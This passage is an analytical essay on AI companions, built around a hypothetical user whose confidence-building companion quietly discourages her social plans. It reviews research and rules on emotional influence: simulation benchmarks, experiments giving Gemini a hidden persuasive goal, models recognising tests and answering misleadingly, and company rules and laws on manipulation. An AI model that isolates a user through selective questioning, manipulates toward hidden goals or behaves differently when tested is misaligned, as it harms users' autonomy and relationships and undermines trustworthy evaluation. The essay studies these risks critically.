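Companions did better where a fixed rule applies, such as discouraging physical harm or protecting private data. They did worst in areas close to what Ruth asked for in January. Each figure averages only 18 trials, one for each combination of model and persona, so small differences between rows mean little.

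The models gave the safest responses to users with low vulnerability, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B-A22B both did worse with moderately vulnerable users than with highly vulnerable ones. When teenagers tested the limits of intimacy, all six models scored lowest with the moderately vulnerable persona. Shen and colleagues suggest that open distress triggers a model's safeguards, while gradual hints about secrecy or exclusivity don't. Ruth would be easy to miss for the same reason, since she is lonely at lunch but never in crisis.

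A short test would also reveal some of these weaknesses, so a developer could find them cheaply before paying for a month of simulation. Emotional dependence was one of the weakest areas overall, but its scores fell comparatively little after the first day, which suggests that the problem was often visible from the start.

Shen and colleagues also don't describe giving any companion in their trials a reward or a target for changing its user, which is the feature that matters most here. They tested how ordinary models behave in a long relationship. A model that has spent months trying to make someone more confident may behave differently.

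### A model plays the user and a model judges

To check the judge, three experts in psychology, education and AI safety scored 100 conversations without seeing its scores. The judge's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was strongest for clearly safe and clearly unsafe conversations. Shen and colleagues recommend using the judge for screening and leaving borderline cases to experts.

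The researchers report no comparison between their simulated users and real people. Experts helped choose which models would play each age group, and the aim is believable behaviour rather than a representative sample. There is also a good ethical reason to simulate, since nobody should expose children to a companion to see whether it harms them. But as with Williams and colleagues' simulated patients, the result depends on an assumption about users, in this case the director model's estimate of how each conversation changes them.

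Comparisons of simulated and real users in other settings have been discouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. The simulators were too cooperative, gave too much information at once and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. They also rated the conversations more favourably than people did. Using a more capable model did not reliably make a simulator more realistic.

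*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) likewise found that 24 simulators failed to reproduce the range of real users' behaviour in coding and writing tasks. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total score on questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, and found that the simulated patients answered the individual questions differently. Comparing only total scores would have missed this difference. Model judges may also fail to detect such faults. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated patients with depression, cites a study in which model judges' ratings of realism moved in the opposite direction from experts' ratings.

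It is hard to tell which way these errors would bias a test of companions. A simulated user who is too agreeable might give up the choir sooner than a real person would, which would exaggerate the danger. But simulated users also keep coming back, while some real users quit. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 439 Character.AI users answered a second survey about a year after the first, and 108 of them had stopped using chatbots. A simulation in which nobody gets bored or quits can't show whether a companion keeps people by helping them or by making it hard to leave.

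Results also depend on which model judges the replies. For *CoMPASS*, Singh and colleagues had a model play users who grew increasingly attached to a chatbot over up to 12 turns. They ran 800 conversations with eight models, and two judge models scored every reply. The judges ranked the eight models in almost the same order, but they disagreed on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons of whether a particular kind of pressure made a model worse. One judge put the gap between the best and worst models at 7.1 to 1, and the other put it at 2.4 to 1. Theater-Stage-Judge uses only one judge, so its ranking of the models is probably more reliable than its exact scores.

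A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a few laboratory studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and gave misleading answers. A month of scenes written to provoke a particular fault might give a model more clues that it is being tested than a single question would. Singh and colleagues saw no sign of suspicion in their conversations, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

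Researchers could test a simulator by checking whether it reproduces a result already found in people. In the four-week UK trial, participants found a warm AI less engaging as time passed but became sadder about their conversations ending. If simulated users given the same AI didn't show this pattern, researchers shouldn't trust the simulator's forecast for a year. *RealCompanion*, which contains every message that ten people sent to an AI companion over several months, offers another check. Ten people are too few to represent all users, but enough to show that a simulator is unrealistic if its users never change their minds or drop a subject.

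### INTIMA and other short tests

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) tested how models reply to a single emotional message. They studied 53 Reddit posts about AI companions and identified behaviours such as naming the AI, confiding in it and preferring it to people. Language models then wrote 368 messages covering 31 of these behaviours. Four models from 2025 each answered every message once, and a fifth model judged whether each answer encouraged companionship, set a boundary or did neither.

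All four models encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries, Gemma-3 most of all and Phi-4 least. The models also tended to set weaker boundaries when users seemed more vulnerable. When a user claimed that the AI was growing as a person, every model explained that it wasn't, but the models were less consistent with users who depended on them. Claude-4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users talked about love or friendship, but it was among the least likely to set boundaries when users disclosed a vulnerability.

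INTIMA would probably catch a companion that told Ruth it understood her better than anyone else, but it would miss the question about the choir. It counts a reply as isolating only if the reply presents the AI as better than human company, which the companion never did. INTIMA also gives the model no history and no goal, so a growth companion might answer all 368 messages well and still spend a year trying to change Ruth. The test's reliance on one judge is easier to fix. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the test with three judges, and all three disagreed with one another in only about 1.6% of cases.

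*CompanionBench* (2026) argues that a single score for warmth or empathy rewards flattery, which a good companion should resist. It scores substance separately from warmth. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, though they are very good at staying in character.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Tests with simulated users can't show whether attempts at manipulation work on people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested this with 10,101 participants in nine experiments in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards that argued for one side, and others discussed the subject with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges.

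The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. They told one version to use manipulative techniques and the other only to pursue the goal, without deceiving anyone or inventing facts. In the policy experiments, a judge model checked replies for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the first version and 8.8% from the second.

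The second version is closer to Ruth's companion, because it has a goal for the user but no instruction to manipulate. It still used these techniques in about one reply in eleven, which suggests that a goal alone can produce some manipulation. One difference is that Ruth knows her companion's goal.

More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. In the policy experiments, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while speaking badly of other people and making participants doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, but they are a reason for concern about the companion's remark that Ruth's sister tends to worry and make things worse, which a developer who counted only guilt trips would miss.

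Results in one area also didn't predict results in another. The model was most persuasive about investments and least about health, and people in India often responded differently from those in the UK and the US. Akbulut and colleagues left companionship and mental health for future work. Their method measures beliefs before and after a conversation and includes a comparison group, so it could show whether one sitting with a companion shifts what people want, but it would not detect a companion that moved Ruth by one point a week. The model also used more manipulative techniques with simulated participants than with real ones, which is another reason for caution about simulation.

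### A million and a half real conversations

The largest study of real use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes from Anthropic and two outside research groups. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Language models classified the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read private messages.

They looked for "disempowerment", which they define in terms of the user's own beliefs and values. A conversation is disempowering if it leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really theirs, or acting against their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for each of these:

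| Potential harm | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion that someone is persecuting them |
| Distorted value judgements | A user relies on Claude to decide who is right and wrong |
| Distorted actions | A user hands over many personal decisions and sends messages as Claude wrote them |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Such potential was also more common when users showed signs of attachment, reliance or vulnerability.

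In some conversations the harm had clearly happened. People sent partners or relatives drafts that Claude had written, then came back to express regrets such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found such signs of distorted action in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that someone had adopted a false belief in 0.048%.

Users' ratings were a poor guide to these problems. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when users had visibly acted on advice or judgements that weren't their own, often because they regretted it. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, perhaps because they didn't know it was false. The sample includes only users who chose to rate a conversation, and nobody knows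 how they would have rated a different reply.

The researchers then examined a preference model, which developers use to reward replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose the best from larger and larger groups of these replies. The share of disempowering replies among those chosen hardly changed as the groups grew, whereas it would have fallen if the model had penalised them. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but this didn't teach it to favour replies that protect a user's independence.

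This study avoids the main weakness of the simulations because its users are real and brought their own problems. Its main weakness is that it examines each conversation separately. Suppose someone like Ruth has 300 conversations a year. If severe distortion of beliefs were spread evenly over all conversations, about one such user in five would experience it at least once in a year. If it were concentrated in a few people, most would never experience it, and those few might experience it every week. The researchers can't tell which is closer to the truth because they didn't link conversations by the same person.

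This method could flag an evening when Ruth asked her companion to write a message to her sister and sent it unchanged. It would be less likely to flag the choir, because the companion raised that question itself and Ruth never handed her judgement over. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements in the 1.5 million conversations. They warn against taking this as good news, because their method can confirm a case only if the user notices the harm and mentions it in the same conversation, whereas Ruth thanks the companion in December.

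### Testing a companion that has a goal

A developer could combine these methods to test the growth goal itself. One version of the companion would have the goal of making Ruth more confident, and another would have the same memory and manner but no such goal. Each would talk to the same simulated users for a simulated year. Reviewers would then compare whole histories without knowing which version produced them. For example, they could check how often each version questioned an invitation and how often it questioned an evening alone.

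The developer would also need a measure that the companion couldn't improve by pleasing its user. For Ruth, that might be how well she handled phone calls with a stranger, played by a model that knew nothing about the companion. If her ratings rose over the year but the calls went no better, the companion would have failed, even if every reply had been kind.

With such a simulation, a developer could reject a bad companion before anyone used it, but couldn't show that a companion was safe for real people. To show that, the developer would have to randomly assign volunteers to the two versions and keep in touch with all of them, including those who stopped using the companion. By the end of a year-long trial, the developer may have replaced the model several times.

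## Company rules and laws on emotional influence

A year-long trial would protect Ruth only if somebody had to act on its results. A developer might act on them because of its own published rules or because a law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on how their models should influence people, and California, New York, China and the European Union have laws that can apply to AI companions. The company rules describe Ruth's problem more closely than most of the laws do, but she has no direct way to enforce those rules.

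### Anthropic and reliance that a person would endorse

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) says Claude should consider what a user asks for, the aim behind the request, and the user's right to make decisions about their own life. Claude should also give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user", without being paternalistic or dishonest.

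They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" that reliance. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can simply write it, unless they have said that they want to improve their own abilities. Ruth said this in January, so a companion that wrote every awkward email for her would encourage the wrong kind of reliance. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, it should provide that support while showing that it cares about their having other sources of it.

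The constitution describes manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may offer evidence and arguments, and may appeal to emotions where the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. Deception includes selective emphasis and misleading framing as well as false statements. By that standard, Ruth's companion arguably deceived her by raising doubts only about plans that involved other people, even though each of its questions was fair. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does unasked, and the companion questioned Ruth's wish to join a choir without being asked.

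Anthropic relies mostly on Claude's judgement and sets few fixed rules. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person. They accept that clear rules make violations easier to identify. For example, a reviewer can easily check whether a companion recommended a therapist, but not whether it gave "appropriate weight" to someone's flourishing. Claude's constitution does not include manipulating a user among its seven absolute prohibitions, which cover matters such as weapons capable of mass casualties, but Anthropic does want honesty, including non-manipulation, to work almost like an absolute rule.

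Other companies can build a companion on Claude with a different name and personality, but they may not instruct it to use deceptive tactics that could harm users. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, but some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it.

### OpenAI and decisions the user has not made

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency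 means making people better able to understand their situation and decide what to do about it. Care extends to everyone the model's work affects, which in Ruth's case would include the sister she no longer rings.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the passage of the Spec closest to Ruth's case. The passage rejects both a model that optimises for immediate approval and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond to more information or more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

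日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new text with the previous version, gives the example of a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding. Ordering the cake without comment would ignore the earlier request, and refusing outright would give that request too much weight.

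Other rules in the new version concern the user's growth. When a request conflicts with the user's stated wish to learn a skill, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose between handing over the task and working on it together. It shouldn't turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. Within the user's own goals, it should encourage contact with other people, and it shouldn't become a substitute for relationships.

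Ruth's companion recorded her refusal of the promotion as avoidance, which was its own inference. OpenAI's rules on memory would have caught this mistake. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German summary of the rules, reports that GPT must distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference. If a user asks how it has used its memories of them, it must answer fully and accurately.

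Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. The lava cake example supports this criticism, because the old request and the new one plainly conflict and the whole matter takes one evening. Ruth's wish for company faded over nine months, and she never asked on any single evening for the opposite of what she had wanted in January.

The Spec is also a statement of intent, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI revised the Spec twice in 2026, in August and October, so a companion that ran on its models throughout the year would have worked under three versions.

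### Acting for someone's long-term good

Both companies leave the final decision to the user. If someone chooses something legal but very dangerous, Anthropic wants Claude to express concern and respect the choice. They differ on what the model may consider before the user decides. Anthropic makes a user's long-term flourishing one of Claude's own considerations, including aspects the user hasn't mentioned. OpenAI asks its model to work from what the user has said, or would probably say after some thought, and to check with the user. In March 2026, OpenAI similarly described benefiting humanity as the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

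In most of Ruth's year the two documents would lead to similar behaviour:

| What happens | Claude, under the constitution | GPT, under the Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth asks for an email when she had wanted to practise calls | Mentions her aim, then writes the email if she still wants it | Explains the trade-off briefly and lets her choose |
| Ruth says she may skip the choir | Can encourage her to go, since connection with people is generally good for someone | Reminds her of what she asked for in January and asks whether this is an exception |
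| Ruth writes in September that she never needed many people | Must weigh respect for her choice against concern about her isolation | May accept this as her new goal, and then has less reason to encourage contact |

The difference matters most in September, when Ruth's goals have changed. OpenAI's instruction to encourage human contact applies within the user's goals. GPT could still remind her of the January request, but it must also consider whether old information is out of date. Anthropic lists fostering isolation among the things people generally recognise as harmful, whatever the user's current aims. Claude would therefore have a reason to raise the subject even if Ruth no longer wanted friends, but it could also more easily impose a view of the good life on someone who is happy alone.

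Neither document covers the possibility that the model produced the new goal. A person's approval on reflection is a sound test of their reliance on the companion if they reflect independently of it. Ruth approves in December, but she reflects with the companion's help, so her reflection is not independent.

### OpenAI's figures on emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a benchmark for emotional reliance and an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. More than 170 mental health experts helped the company improve how the model responds to distress. OpenAI says responses that fall short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common across the areas it worked on.

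*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, a blog post from the same day, estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI was then reporting about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be around 1.2 million people. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, OpenAI's automated graders scored the updated model as behaving as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the earlier GPT-5. The company also said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for later models.

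The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the 50% doesn't mean that half of ordinary replies were bad. Human experts who graded replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests that the 97% score depends partly on how OpenAI set the standard. The weekly estimate could also change a great deal under a stricter or looser definition of attachment.

OpenAI looked for signs such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Ruth might never show these signs, because she talks to her companion for twenty minutes a day, goes to work and says she feels better. The benchmark tests how a model replies to someone who already seems too reliant, but Ruth's companion started the conversations that led her to withdraw.

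### What the laws require

California and New York both have laws that explicitly regulate AI companions. New York's law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025. California's governor signed SB 243, a response to worries about children and suicide, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

China's Cyberspace Administration published draft measures on human-like interactive services in December 2025. It issued the final measures with four other government bodies in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The draft shows the regulator's approach most fully, but the final wording would apply in a real case.

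Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of any AI system since 2 February 2025. The Act has no special rules on companions.

| Law | Whom it covers | Rules on dependence or manipulation | Reports to officials | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Operators of chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | No general rule; known minors get a reminder to take a break every three hours | Yearly from July 2027, on crisis referrals and suicide protocols | An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
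| New York, Article 47 | Operators of systems that remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a personal dialogue | No general rule; users get a reminder that they aren't talking to a human | None | Up to $15,000 a day, in an action by the attorney general |
| China, draft measures | Providers of services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with the public | Providers may not design for dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact | Safety assessments, for example once a service has a million registered users | Warnings, orders to correct faults, and suspension of the service |
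| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU | A ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | None under the ban itself | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California and New York require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. California also requires a notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. New York requires a similar notice at the start of an interaction and every three hours in a long one. Operators there don't have to give the opening notice more than once a day.

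Regulators have also used older laws against companion apps. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for violations that included processing people's data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages. The case did not establish whether Replika manipulated anyone. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test their chatbots for harm and make money from engagement. The FTC was mainly concerned about children and teenagers, and its orders were not findings of wrongdoing. In November 2025 New York's governor wrote to companion companies to tell them that the state's new law had taken effect.

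### Ruth's year in California and New York

Suppose Ruth lives in California. Her companion falls under SB 243, since it remembers her and meets some of her social needs. But she is an adult, she knows it is an AI, and she has never mentioned self-harm. If the operator has the required suicide protocol, the companion could talk her out of the choir without the operator breaking any rule in the statute.

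Ruth could sue only if a violation of SB 243 had injured her. Even if she proved that the companion had made her lose several friendships, she would have no violation to link to that loss. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but legislators removed that requirement. It might have helped users whose companions try to stop them from leaving, but it would probably have missed a companion that didn't push for more than twenty minutes a day.

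Ruth's companion closely fits New York's definition, which covers systems that ask unprompted, emotion-based questions like the one about the choir. The law uses such questions to identify companions but doesn't restrict what the questions are for. If the operator had a suicide protocol and reminded Ruth that she wasn't talking to a human, the attorney general would have no case under Article 47.

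The FTC can also use a more general American law against unfair or deceptive practices. An unfair practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The FTC would have to show that losing friends was such an injury, while the company pointed to a year of rising ratings. Deception might be easier to prove if the company had advertised that its companion strengthened people's friendships, because the FTC could compare that claim with the company's own data. A vaguer promise, such as helping Ruth to become more herself, would be harder to test.

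The FTC might also treat a company's false claim to follow a published code as deceptive. That case would be harder to make against OpenAI, because it has publicly admitted that its models don't fully follow the Spec.

### Ruth's year in the European Union

The EU ban comes closer, but each part of it would need proof. A national authority would have to show that:

- the companion used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
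- these appreciably impaired Ruth's ability to make an informed decision;
- she made a decision that she wouldn't otherwise have made;
- the result was significant harm, or was reasonably likely to be.

Despite the word "purposefully", Article 5 could apply to a developer who only wanted Ruth to become more confident. It applies if a technique has the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and the Act's introduction makes clear that the provider needn't intend the harm. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 also recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending this. For example, Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned in training to exploit easily led users. However, the guidelines don't bind the courts, and a developer could still argue that a habit nobody chose isn't purposeful.

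The remaining parts are harder to prove. A good therapist might ask any of the companion's questions, and Ruth had weeks to think. She decided slowly, through many small refusals, so an authority would struggle to point to one informed decision that the companion impaired. Harm is also in doubt, because Ruth is the best-placed witness and would say that she is happier. The authority could argue that losing most of one's friends is a significant psychological harm even for someone who doesn't yet feel it, but it would be asking a court to overrule Ruth's view of her own life.

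Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Ruth's loneliness isn't on that list. If a condition such as severe social anxiety counted as a disability, the authority might have a stronger case. The Act's introduction leaves room for lawful psychological treatment, but a companion sold to build confidence that provides no treatment could not easily rely on that exception.

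### Ruth's year in China

The Chinese draft deals most directly with what happened to Ruth. Besides the rule against designing a service to replace social contact, it bars services from damaging people's relationships and from using emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions. A regulator could act without a complaint from Ruth, and under the rule on damaging relationships it might not need to show that she suffered any other harm.

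The rule on design goals would be hard to enforce. Ruth's developer set out to build confidence, and its documents would show this. To prove a forbidden goal, the regulator would have to argue that a company designs for whatever its training rewards, even if nobody at the company wanted the result. The ban on harming users' relationships avoids this problem, but it is so broad that it could cover a companion that helped someone leave a violent partner. Officials would have to decide which relationships deserved protection, and a government could use that power for its own ends.

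The draft would also require providers to assess how dependent their users are and to step in when users show signs of addiction. After two hours of continuous use, the service would have to suggest a break, and it couldn't obstruct a user who wanted to leave. Ruth's short daily sessions would never trigger the two-hour reminder. A dependence assessment might show that she had stopped mentioning other people, if the provider checked for that.

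### The evidence

Whoever brought the case would need records, most of which the company holds:

| Evidence | Who has it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | The company, and Ruth if the app lets her keep them | Whether the companion questioned invitations more often than evenings alone |
| Stored notes about Ruth | The company | Whether it recorded its own guesses as facts about her |
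| Sunday ratings | The company | That she felt better, which helps the defence |
| Training rewards and comparisons between versions | The company | Whether ratings favoured versions that discouraged social contact |
| Messages, calendars and friends' accounts | Ruth and her friends | When she began to see people less |

In the EU, Ruth could use data protection law to ask for a copy of her personal data, including what the companion had stored about her. That right wouldn't give her the training records or other users' results. In an American lawsuit, she could demand internal documents, but she would first need a legal claim strong enough to survive the company's first attempt to have it dismissed.

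The conversations could at least establish the pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth mentioned 30 plans over the year, 15 with other people and 15 alone. The companion questioned 12 of them, all with other people. If it had picked 12 of the 30 at random, the chance of this would be

C(15, 12) / C(30, 12) = 455 / 86,493,225,

or about one in 190,000. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k plans from n. The companion evidently treated the two kinds of plan differently. It might have had a good reason, since Ruth dreaded social plans and had no doubts about evenings at home, and a careful friend would also ask more about the things she dreaded.

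To prove that the companion caused her withdrawal, somebody would also have to estimate what she would have done without it. She was already avoiding people in January. Her friends could describe when the invitations stopped, but they couldn't say whether she would have withdrawn anyway. The company could compare thousands of similar users who used different versions of the companion, and might find that one version's users mentioned fewer friends by the end of the year.

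SB 243 and Article 47 don't require a company to make that comparison, and a company that never measures its users' friendships has no damaging result to hand over. From July 2027, California will require operators to report how often they referred users to crisis services. Legislators could model a better rule on that report, also requiring operators to state what their companions are rewarded for in training and to report whether users who stay for a year see other people more or less than they did at the start.
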